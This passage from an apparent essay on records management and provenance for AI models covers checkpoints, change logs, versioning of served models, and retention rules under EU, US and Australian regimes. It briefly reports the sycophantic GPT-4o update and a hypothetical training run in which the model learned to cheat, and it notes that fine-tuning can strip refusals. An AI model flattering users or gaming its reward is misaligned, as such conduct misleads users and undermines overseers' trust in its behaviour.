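The customers' input now changes the stored object itself, so the object fails the test for a record that the catalogue passed. Duranti and Thibodeau doubt that anything whose own rules keep changing could be a record, except perhaps as a draft. They argue that if software can rewrite itself, nobody can recall which process produced a given result, and the system needs modifying. Duranti mentions the gentler terms "potential records" and "records in becoming" for objects that their creator has not yet completed and closed. The customer-service model would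 remain a record in becoming until the company switched it off.

In a footnote, Duranti and Thibodeau suggest a remedy for documents that are never finished. The system can have termination points, when it produces a document that attests to its state. Its owner can set these points in advance, choose them at random, or have the system trigger them when certain conditions occur.

Developers already do something very close to this when they save checkpoints. Mehta's run had a termination point every 500 steps. Random points would be useful to an auditor because a developer could not make the model look better beforehand. A save triggered just before any change to the reward function would preserve the model as it was under the old function.

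Checkpoints also avoid an objection that Duranti and Thibodeau raise against their own remedy. They say a frozen copy is a different document, which may show the system's state at one moment but cannot do what the live one does. This is true of a printout from VanMap, but a full checkpoint can answer questions and continue training exactly as the live model would have.

Versions of the model between termination points are still not saved. If the company saves its customer-service model every midnight, a customer who gets a harmful answer at 15:00 has spoken to a version that no file contains, 750 updates after the last save and 450 before the next.

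### A change log instead of fixed content

InterPARES had considered a more radical answer in its first phase, which Duranti and Thibodeau describe in another footnote. An organisation could drop the requirement that the object stay fixed, provided the system tracked and preserved every change to it. The requirement would then apply to the log. Once the object was no longer in active use, the record would consist of its last state, the complete log of changes and the metadata of both, all of which would have to stay intact.

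Duranti and Thibodeau consider this conceptually sound only if the creator actually uses this set of objects as its record. They consider such use very unlikely because it would be "highly impractical", and they do not develop the idea further.

Heather MacNeil, who chaired the InterPARES task force on authenticity, was less dismissive than others in the project. Her task force had found surprisingly few records in the systems it studied. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, she suggests that archivists might worry less about whether a record is complete and unchangeable, and more about whether the system can track changes and how to manage that tracking over time. She still thought fixity was desirable. She did not want to keep every change, but archivists would need defensible reasons for the ones they left out.

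She also had practical doubts about logs. Several organisations had told the task force that their audit trails kept their records authentic, but the task force could not establish which actions the trails covered or what they recorded about each one. Such a trail would be a poor substitute for fixed content.

A complete log is much more practical in automated training than in an office, where it depends on what people remember to enter and on many programs that were not designed to work together. In training, a program makes nearly every change and can log each one as it happens. The condition about use is also easier to meet, since engineers already rely on checkpoints and logs to recover a run. The team that retrained Olmo 3 used the saved state and the instructions for continuing as its working record of the run.

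The proposal needs one important change, though. Working backwards from the last state suits a contract's title, but for weights it would mean storing all the previous values. At 140 GB for each copy of the customer-service model, that comes to 168 TB a day. Nor can the company simply run the training backwards, because calculating an update requires the weights as they were before it. It has to work forwards from an earlier state, using the data that went into each update. If a conversation averages 2,000 tokens at 4 bytes each, a day's data comes to

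$$120{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 4\ \text{bytes} \approx 1\ \text{GB}$$

The company should therefore keep the log and the first state rather than the last. To recover the model as it was at 15:00, it would load the midnight checkpoint, including the optimizer state, and repeat 750 updates with the logged conversations.

Regular saves reduce the amount of training an investigator has to repeat to recover an earlier state. In Mehta's run, recovering the state at a randomly chosen step would mean repeating about 250 steps on average, or 12.5 hours of training at 20 steps an hour. With only the starting checkpoint, reaching the final steps would take 300 hours. The step log also contains the answers that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, so the investigator can train on those instead of having the model generate them again.

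Replaying logged updates to recover a model's earlier state works only if the training is deterministic and the log is complete. Suppose a customer asks the company to delete a conversation that was used in the 09:00 update. Once the conversation is gone, nobody can repeat that update or recover any later state from that day. The company could save a full checkpoint of the model as it was just after the update before deleting the conversation, but the customer might object that the weights still contain some of what she said.

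Duranti and Thibodeau's conclusion was right for a city office in 2006, but it no longer holds for a deterministic training run, where a log with regular checkpoints can do what they thought impractical. It still holds for most systems that learn from the public, because their owners cannot promise to keep every input.

### How common continual training is

Recommendation systems already work much like the customer-service example. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built to learn from users' behaviour as it happens. About once a minute, the training program sends the live model changed values for the part that represents individual users and items. It updates the rest about once a day. The system saves a full snapshot only daily, to recover from failures, so the model state that determined what a user saw at a given minute probably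 no longer exists.

The leading language models of 2026 still mostly reach users as finished versions. A developer trains a model, tests it, releases it and starts on a successor. Publicly described training runs, such as Marin's and DeepSeek's, follow this pattern. When a chatbot remembers a user's name, it is usually because the product has saved a note and adds it to later prompts, not because the model's weights have changed.

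User feedback changes a model's weights in separate rounds of training. Cesarano and Monperrus describe software that collects ratings and indirect signs, such as how heavily a user edits an answer or whether she gives up, and passes them on for further training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days, which was possible because the company still had the previous version.

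Rounds of retraining can be short. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that it retrained its code suggestion model several times a day on users' reactions. It needed one and a half to two hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. This is about as close to continuous learning as public accounts of commercial language models get, but each set of users still used a particular checkpoint, which Cursor could have kept.

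For language models, weights that change in place are currently a smaller problem than how quickly developers replace one model with another. An archive can handle a dozen checkpoints a day if somebody decides to keep them. The greater difficulty is that users may have no way of knowing that a model was replaced. In its account, OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name.

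### One name for many served models

A model's name in a product refers to a served model, which combines weights with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), filters, tools and routing. Any of these can change without the others. Cesarano and Monperrus note that filters can block or rewrite an answer, or make the model try again, so the product behaves quite differently from the model the developer tested.

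The best-known evidence of such change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, and accuracy had seemed to fall from 98% to 2%. The March model tended to answer that a number was prime and the June model that it was not, so testing only primes made a change in habit look like a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues then added numbers that were not prime, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. They attributed part of the remaining fall to the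 June model being less likely to work through the problem step by step when told to. A different prompt might have restored some of the accuracy. The change in behaviour could still break software that had worked in March, and it is what matters for a record of what users received.

Cesarano and Monperrus cite the study as a case in which customers could not go back to an earlier version. This was true of the ChatGPT website, but OpenAI offered programmers both dated versions at the same time, and the researchers could not have made their comparison without them.

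OpenAI and Anthropic now routinely offer fixed versions of this kind through the interfaces they sell to programmers. A customer can request a general name and get whichever version the developer currently assigns to it, or request a fixed version, often with a date in its name, until the developer retires it. Users of the chat products have less choice. Both companies publish release notes, and Anthropic also publishes dated copies of the main system prompts for its chat app. Release notes typically describe what users will notice, but they do not give the old and new state of each part, as a change entry would.

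A fixed version name covers only some of the served model:

| Part | Does a fixed version name pin it? | What the developer should save at each change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, by the developer's promise | The checkpoint and its hash |
| System prompt | Only if the customer writes it | The full text |
| Filters | Usually not | The rules, or the filter model and its hash |
| Tools and search indexes | Usually not | The version and date |
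| Routing | It pins the model, but not the servers | The routing rules |
| Software that runs the model | Usually not | The code version and settings |

An incident at Anthropic shows how much the lower rows can matter. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of Claude's answers became worse that August and September. One cause was that Anthropic's software sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The weights had not changed, so a record of the weights alone would not have shown the cause.

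The archivists who studied VanMap also had to preserve layers that changed at different speeds. Dingwall and colleagues considered saving the whole map at regular intervals, but this would have stored unchanged layers repeatedly and, if a layer changed twice between saves, lost the first change. They preferred to save each layer whenever it changed. To show the map as it was on 3 March, the software would fetch the latest version of every layer up to that date.

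They tried this with a sample of layers captured on two dates, and the software found the right versions and displayed them in a different mapping program. Assuming about 50 saved layers a week, they estimated that the method would add only 2.5 GB a year to a system of about one terabyte. The method suits a served model well because the weights, the only very large part, change least often, while the prompts and routing rules that change frequently take up almost no space.

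Dingwall and colleagues also considered saving every view that staff used for a decision. They rejected this mainly because staff would have had to explain each time what the map was for. Their preferred method therefore preserved the map but not its connection to particular decisions, and they hoped better written procedures would supply that connection.

VanMap had one current version at any moment, but an AI developer can send 5% of users to a new model while the rest stay on the old one, so the date alone does not identify which model a user received. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend recording with each response which versions produced it. In their example, a product's answers get worse during a fortnight in which one team rebuilds the search index, another tightens a filter and a third edits the system prompt. Response times and error rates look normal, and without the version numbers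 the company cannot tell which change caused the decline.

Unlike Vancouver's planners, the serving software can add this information automatically. It could hash a list of all the versions in use and attach the hash to the answer. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a billion answers a day would take up 32 GB, less than a quarter of the size of one copy of the customer-service model. A user who kept the answer and its hash could later ask the developer for the matching list. If Monday's and Tuesday's answers had different hashes, the user would know that something had changed, even if the name on the screen was the same.

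## How regulators already handle changing models

When regulators approve a product, they also have to decide how far it can change before the approval lapses, so they can't leave open whether a changing system is one record or many, as archivists can. European medicines inspectors are considering a rule under which any change to an AI model would require considering whether to test it again. The US FDA approves some changes to medical devices in advance. The European Union's guidelines on general-purpose models base the decision on who makes a change and how much computing it takes, and California largely leaves the decision to the developer.

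### Medicines: only models that stay the same

Drug manufacturers in the EU follow a code called good manufacturing practice (GMP), and government inspectors visit their factories to check. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which links inspectorates in different countries, published a draft annex on AI, *Annex 22*, and invited comments until October. The draft covers models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An example would be a camera system that rejects cracked tablets.

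The draft would allow only static models with deterministic output for critical work. A static model's parameters are final, so it doesn't learn from new data, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, other models, including generative AI and large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Factories could still use them for less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

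The draft does not explain why it excludes models that keep learning, but the reason is easy to infer. A factory tests a model against criteria it set beforehand, and the result applies only to the model it tested. If the model then learns from 10,000 more tablets, the factory has not tested the version it is now running.

Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector on the drafting team, gave a fuller explanation for language models at an industry conference in December 2025, which McGhee (2026) summarises in *Innovation and Regulation*. He said that language models state false things confidently, and that their training pushes them to answer when they lack the information. This is a better argument than the one about determinism, because determinism makes an error easier to reproduce but no less likely. With a recorded seed and deterministic software, a language model can give identical output every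 time, even when that output is wrong.

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that the drafting group had finished reviewing the comments by April, and that one of the main objections was that the annex should not ban particular technologies outright.

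The exclusion may therefore be dropped. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop, which opened on 30 June, where the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and how safeguards could stay effective when someone updates or retrains the underlying model. Alstrup had described three options: keep the ban, allow language models with human review, or rely on technical safeguards. He doubted that human review would work well at scale, since people become less vigilant when the output they check is usually right.

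The draft's rules on change are worth borrowing, whatever happens to the exclusion. Before a factory starts using a tested model, it must put the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. It must then document every change to any of them and decide whether to test the model again, and it must fully justify a decision not to. Changes to the physical objects the model examines also count, so a factory that gives its tablets a shinier coating has to consider a new test even though the model's weights haven't changed. The factory also needs a way to detect unauthorised changes to the model, and a hash would be enough.

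In the Pharmaceutical Online article, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where a model's use changed but its weights did not. A drug company had built a model to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from the factory's procedures. The model was trained on data from a site that makes sterile products, and the company then used it at a packaging site. The words it relied on, such as "sterile", did not appear there, so it rated every deviation medium or low. Staff approved each rating because each looked plausible, and the pattern emerged only when Bhandari's review compared several months of results. The company now treats use at a new site as a formal change. As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, a record of the weights alone would not have revealed the problem.

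The draft applies the audit trail to test data rather than to training. If a factory sets test data aside before training, the people who train the model must never have had access to it, and the system must log every access and change. The factory must also record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. The count is useful because a team that tests fifty candidate models on the same data and keeps the best one has partly fitted its choice to that data. Rules like these would also make it less likely that test questions end up in the training data, as they did in Marin's Bison run.

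The factory must keep both the test documentation and the test data, and treat the access logs like other GMP documents. *Chapter 4* (European Commission, 2011) sets the retention periods. A factory must keep batch records until one year after the batch expires or five years after a qualified person certifies it, whichever is later. It must keep the raw data from validation, the testing that shows a process works, for at least as long as the records of every batch whose release relied on that data. *Chapter 4* also requires corrections to leave the original entry readable, much as 21 CFR Part 11 does in the United States.

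Suppose a factory uses one version of its tablet camera from January 2027 to December 2029, and the last batch has a shelf life of three years. That batch expires in December 2032, so the first rule requires keeping records until December 2033 and the second until December 2034. If the factory treats the camera's test data as validation data, it has to keep that data for almost eight years. The period depends on the products the model affected rather than the model's age. The same principle would suit AI developers, because a model can influence other models through fine-tuning and distillation long after its release.

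### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its software every few months could have to apply each time. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the company doesn't need to apply again.

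The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and calls for a plan in three parts. The December 2024 issue of the guidance describes them in detail:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also explains whether software or people will make the change, how often, and whether every device will receive the same one.
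2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the scores the new version must reach.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its approved plan lets the company retrain it every quarter on X-rays from the same kinds of patients and extend it to two named models of scanner. Each new version must find at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a specified test.

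| Proposed update | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Retrained on new X-rays, finds 94% | The company documents and releases it |
| Adds one of the named scanners, finds 93% | The company documents and releases it |
| Retrained on new X-rays, finds 90% | The company cannot release it under the plan |
| Finds 94%, but on a test the plan does not allow | Probably needs a new application |
| Also looks for broken ribs | Needs a new application |

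In the fourth row, the change itself was in the plan and the score was high enough, but the company didn't follow the approved method. The guidance is only a recommendation, but departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under federal law, and the FDA can ask a court to stop its sale.

For each update, the company documents the change, its analysis and the approval in its quality system. The FDA also recommends that the label describe the changes, the data used for them and current performance, and explain how users will hear about updates, for instance through a version history.

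The plan has its own version number, which appears in the FDA's letter of authorisation. Changing the plan generally requires a new review. Otherwise a company could get approval for a strict plan and loosen it later.

Another rule deals with gradual drift. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. A series of small updates therefore can't become the new baseline until the FDA clears the updated device in a later application. A reader comparing two AI models would benefit from the same distinction between the last reviewed version and the latest version in use.

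An approved plan resembles the recorded plan in the invented training run, where steps that the configuration already determined needed no separate events. But the FDA still requires documents for each planned update, because it wants to know whether the company followed the plan. A provenance standard should also require documents for planned steps when people carry them out.

In principle, the FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself continuously, and suggests that companies set limits on such updates. But according to Healthcare Dive, it had authorised no adaptive AI device by late 2024, so the plans were a way to approve a series of fixed versions. European medicines inspectors and the FDA disagree less than their documents suggest, since both had so far reviewed models that stayed fixed long enough to test.

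The approach would be hard to extend to a frontier language model. A device has a narrow intended use, so the company and the FDA can agree on a test that measures most of what matters. No single score could show that a new version of a chatbot is as safe as the old one for every use. A regulator could still approve limited kinds of change in advance, such as filter updates that pass an agreed test, and require a fuller review of everything else.

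The FDA's quality rules require medical device companies to keep records for the lifetime of the device, and never for less than two years after its release. FDA inspectors can examine these records.

### The EU AI Act: high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider carries out or commissions a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

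Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's approach, but the providers of many high-risk systems do their own assessments, so no outsider approves the planned changes.

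The technical documentation the Act requires must identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions. It must also cover the origin of the training data, planned changes, dated and signed test reports, and relevant changes made during the system's life. A provider that kept all this properly would have a written version history, though the Act does not require the checkpoints to accompany it.

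The Act's automatic logs record events while the system is operating, to help people identify risks and monitor its use, so they would not contain a change in the learning rate during training. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but providers and users need to keep the logs for only six months unless other law or the system's purpose requires longer. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, the company should still have a description of every version but may no longer have the log that shows which version rejected her.

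Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can demand the documentation and the training data. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. These powers are much stronger than anything available to an outside researcher.

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

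The law firm COBALT points out in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes substantially, and that the amending regulation does not define how much change that takes. A company that wants to rely on this exemption in 2029 will need to show what its system was like in 2027, so it has a reason to keep good version records before the Act requires any.

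### General-purpose models: one pretraining run, one model

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Each provider must keep its model's technical documentation up to date, so somebody has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

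Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would therefore count as one model, and the single product name would be legally accurate.

Under a different rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of a fixed threshold. That threshold is $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, and $10^{23}$ for others.

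Mehta's invented run shows how high this bar is. Suppose another company had pretrained Base, with its 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a third of the original computing is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 2.1 \times 10^{24}$$

In Mehta's run the model wrote about 12.8 billion tokens and learned from them. Writing takes about two more operations per weight for each token, which gives

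$$(6 + 2) \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (12.8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

This is about 1/300 of the amount required, so the laboratory would not become the provider of a general-purpose model. Silva would not become one by merging Maths and Chat either, because a merge needs hardly any computing. If the laboratory had pretrained Base itself, Maths, Chat and Blend would all belong to the same model as Base. Mini is harder to classify because it started from new random weights.

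The computing threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small developers from documenting modest fine-tunes, but it poorly measures how much a model has changed. A fine-tune on a few hundred examples can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The draft Annex 22 would require an assessment of a change like that, however little computing it took, while the same fine-tune falls far below the guidelines' threshold.

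A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification. Tracing the modified model back to the original then depends on two sets of documents held by different organizations. The Act also exempts most free and open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation requirement, so it will fill few of the gaps on Hugging Face.

### The Code of Practice and its form

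The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's design, training process, data, computing and energy use.

Several of the form's entries directly concern provenance. The provider gives the names and versions of any general-purpose models that it modified to make this one, and explains the main design choices in training. It describes how it obtained the data, with user data as one of the categories. It also gives evidence of the model's authenticity where available. The suggested evidence is a hash for weights that the provider distributes, and for a model behind an online service it is the web address, which does not identify the weights.

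Signatories must update the form when the information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and keep earlier forms until ten years after the model goes on the market. They also commit to controlling the documentation for quality and integrity, retaining it as evidence of compliance and protecting it from unintended alteration. These duties almost match the definition of a record, and they are the clearest case so far of records practice entering AI regulation. But they cover only the form, not the training logs used to fill it in.

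Under the Commission's idea of a lifecycle, all versions of a model are legally one model, so the ten-year period ends on the same date for all of them. If a provider releases a model in 2027 and is still updating it in 2032, the period ends in 2037. The provider has to keep the form for the 2027 version for ten years but the form for the 2032 version for only five. Counting from the last use of each version, as the medicines rules count from the last batch, would avoid this.

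The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request the form, but the public can't. The Act also requires a public summary of the training content, and the Commission's template for it includes a question about whether the provider trained the model on users' interactions with it. Of all the regimes, this one comes closest to addressing Mestre's question about Claude. The answer is still the provider's own statement, but the AI Office can request the supporting documents and fine a provider that supplies false information.

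### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and publish the new text and their justification within 30 days of any material change.

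Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes intended uses and, for large developers, risk assessment results. SB 53 does not set a threshold for substantial modification. Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to publish a report.

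SB 53 requires a partial version history of safety documents but none of model weights. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but need not keep old checkpoints, their hashes or the training logs. A new safety framework must come with a published justification, like a change entry with a compulsory comment, which is more than MoReq2010 requires for most actions. But SB 53 does not require the old framework to stay online, so readers may be able to compare the two only if somebody saved a copy. The law's only retention period applies when a developer withholds part of a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, and requires it to keep the complete text for five years.

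New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to requiring a version history. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. It would also have required them to keep test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments were a missed opportunity for provenance, because tying retention to the model's deployment makes more sense than keeping redacted passages for five years.

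Neither California's law nor New York's gives outsiders a way to check a developer's account of its training. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from models that developers use internally, and the attorney general can sue over false statements. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. These powers may deter lying, but an official investigating a suspicious training run would find the necessary records only if the developer had chosen to keep them.

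### Australia's rule on version control

The most direct attempt at a versioning rule is the Australian Government's *Statement 7*, part of a technical standard for government agencies. It requires agencies to apply version control to the model, the training and operational data, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Agencies must record dates, authorship, licences and changes since the last version, as well as accountable officials' approval of training datasets and relevant hyperparameters.

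This covers much of what the invented laboratory recorded. Each change to the data mixture would need a record of its date, its author, and the old and new states, and an official would have to approve the new data. But the statement does not require a reason for each change, or any protection against someone rewriting the history.

Agencies using the system are also advised, but not required, to store enough information to restore an earlier state, to let users see which version of each component was in place when the system made a decision, and to put a commit hash in the audit log. A commit is a saved state in a version control program such as Git, and its hash can identify the code, settings and listed data together. An official handling an appeal against a benefits decision could use the hash to find the whole configuration, so the log would not have to repeat it for each decision. A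 commit would usually contain only the hash of a large model, so the agency would still have to store the weights elsewhere.

The government's guidelines for programming interfaces also mandate semantic versioning, and the statement calls for extending them to AI. A semantic version number such as 2.4.1 has three parts, and the first, the major number, increases when a change would break programs that depend on the software. This works for an interface with written rules, but a retrained model may accept the same requests as before and answer some differently. Someone therefore has to decide how much difference justifies a new major number.

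The statement's main limitation is that it exempts third-party software products, leaving them to existing controls. But its introduction extends the duty to capture the information behind a decision to all AI products, including third-party tools that need little or no programming. An agency using a commercial language model must therefore probably record what it can see, such as its own prompts and the model's version name, but not the training. As a result, an Australian agency may keep a better history of a small model it trained itself than of a far larger commercial one.

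Under the Archives Act 1983, agencies must keep documents about a system's design and governance, and they generally may not destroy records without the National Archives' permission. The statement sets no separate retention period for weights, but it is the only one of these regimes that expressly requires keeping versions of the model as well as documents about it.

| Regime | What counts as a new version | What the organisation must log | How long it must keep this | Who may inspect it |
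|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22, EU medicines (not final) | Any change to the model, system, process or objects examined may require a new test | Changes, reasons for not retesting, tests, and access to test data | As for other GMP documents; validation data as long as the batch records that rely on it | Medicines inspectors |
| FDA change control plan | A change outside the plan that affects intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Each change, its analysis and its approval | Lifetime of the device, at least two years from release | FDA |
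| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Technical documentation with changes; events during use | Documentation ten years; logs at least six months | Market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act and Code of Practice, general-purpose models | A new pretraining run, or another company's modification above a third of the original computing | Model Documentation Form and its earlier versions | Until ten years after the model goes on the market | AI Office; the public sees only a summary of training content |
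| SB 53, California | A new or substantially modified model, by the developer's own criteria | Published framework, justified changes to it, and a report for each such model | Five years for redacted text; no period for weights or training logs | The public reads the published documents; the attorney general enforces |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | The public reads the published documents; the Department of Financial Services oversees |
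| *Statement 7*, Australian agencies | Any change to the model, data, training algorithm or hyperparameters | Dates, authors, licences, changes and approvals | Documents until the Archives Act allows disposal; no separate period for weights | No dedicated inspector; the records serve audits, appeals and courts |

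## Which checkpoints and logs to keep, and for how long

Nearly all retention periods that regulators have set apply to documents about a model, so developers mostly decide for themselves how long to keep checkpoints and training logs. Records managers make this kind of decision in advance by giving each type of record a retention schedule, which MoReq2010 calls a disposal schedule.

### Schedules and holds

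A schedule in MoReq2010 tells the organisation to keep a record permanently, review it, transfer it to another system such as an archive, or destroy it. Unless the record is kept permanently, the schedule also sets a trigger that starts the retention period, the length of that period, and a confirmation period in which staff must carry out the action. In an example from the DLM Forum, a record comes up for review two years after its folder closes. The reviewer schedules a second review for one year later, and that review ends in a decision to destroy the record after another six months. The system therefore destroys it three and a half years after the folder closed.

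Records managers prefer to decide whether to keep or destroy a record at the time they file it. The DLM Forum suggests a later review for records whose importance nobody can judge yet, which is usually the case with a checkpoint. The retention period can start on a date that the organisation defines, so a laboratory could start it when it withdraws the last model descended from a checkpoint. Once a schedule applies to a record, the only way to shorten the retention period is for an authorised user to replace the schedule with a different one.

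A disposal hold, or legal hold, suspends destruction, usually because of a lawsuit or an investigation. It can cover one record, a folder or a whole class, including records added later. But a record moved out of a held folder loses its protection unless the hold also names the record itself. A hold placed after the confirmation period has begun is too late, because the instruction to erase the files may already have gone out.

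Holds are more likely to be placed too late during training, because engineers commonly set the training software to keep only the latest few checkpoints, and each older one may be deleted within hours. A hold in the records system would not prevent this unless someone had connected that system to the training software.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with chat logs in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), whose plaintiffs include news publishers. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, applied even when a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that compliance would take "months of engineering time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*. That June, district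 judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) advises companies to build controls that can pause deletion for one product or group of users, and to propose a narrower hold to courts. Both suggestions would help a laboratory. If it saved a 14 TB checkpoint every hour, keeping all of them under a hold would add 336 TB a day, compared with 14 TB for keeping one a day.

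### Why a checkpoint is not an ordinary draft

Archives and universities generally favour destroying drafts. The *Records Retention Schedule and Disposal Authority (RRSDA)* of Simon Fraser University in Canada says working papers "should be destroyed" once the final record is complete. Archives New Zealand's *General Disposal Authority 7* tells public offices to dispose of short-lived records routinely, and the National Archives of Australia's *Normal administrative practice (NAP)* says agencies can consider destroying papers such as background notes and rough calculations. Drafts that contain something important are normally exempt. At UNSW, an Australian university, *Normal Administrative Practice (NAP)* allows staff to destroy a draft only if the final version contains all of its significant information.

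Someone can apply this exception to a contract by reading both versions. If the draft of 3 May has a lower price and a margin note explaining why the price went up, she keeps the draft. She cannot apply it to two checkpoints by reading them. If Mehta had not noticed the cheating in the invented run until a year later, the checkpoint from step 3,500 might have been the only evidence that the behaviour began before that step.

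A checkpoint is more like a recording of a meeting than like a draft. The US National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) lets agencies destroy a recording once they have transcribed it in full. Evaluation results are at best a partial transcript of a checkpoint, so they would not meet this condition for deleting it.

### The National Archives memorandum

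On 21 August 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sent federal agencies a memorandum explaining how these rules apply to AI. The memorandum, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, came with a covering note from William Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer. The guidance binds federal agencies, not AI companies, but it shows how an archive applies its ordinary rules to models.

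Under the Federal Records Act, information becomes a record if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and keeps it, or ought to keep it, as evidence or for its informational value. NARA tells agencies to consider how they used the material: whether they relied on it in a decision, for example, circulated it to others or built it into their systems. It gives these examples:

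| Material | Probably a federal record | Probably not a federal record |
|---|---|---|
| Models and code | Written by or for the agency, or a commercial product changed so much that its code is unique | Commercial software such as ChatGPT or Gemini |
| Training data | Copies of agency records used to train AI | Data the government doesn't own, such as purchased data that must go back to the vendor after training |
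| Audit trails | A trail the agency captures and uses for official business | A trail nobody acts on, or one an employee keeps as a personal reminder |
| Prompts and answers | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Research results that nobody uses |

The rule about modified products is hard to apply to a fine-tune, which may change nearly every weight but leave the code unchanged. A cautious agency would still treat its fine-tunes as records, because NARA also lists models written by or for the agency.

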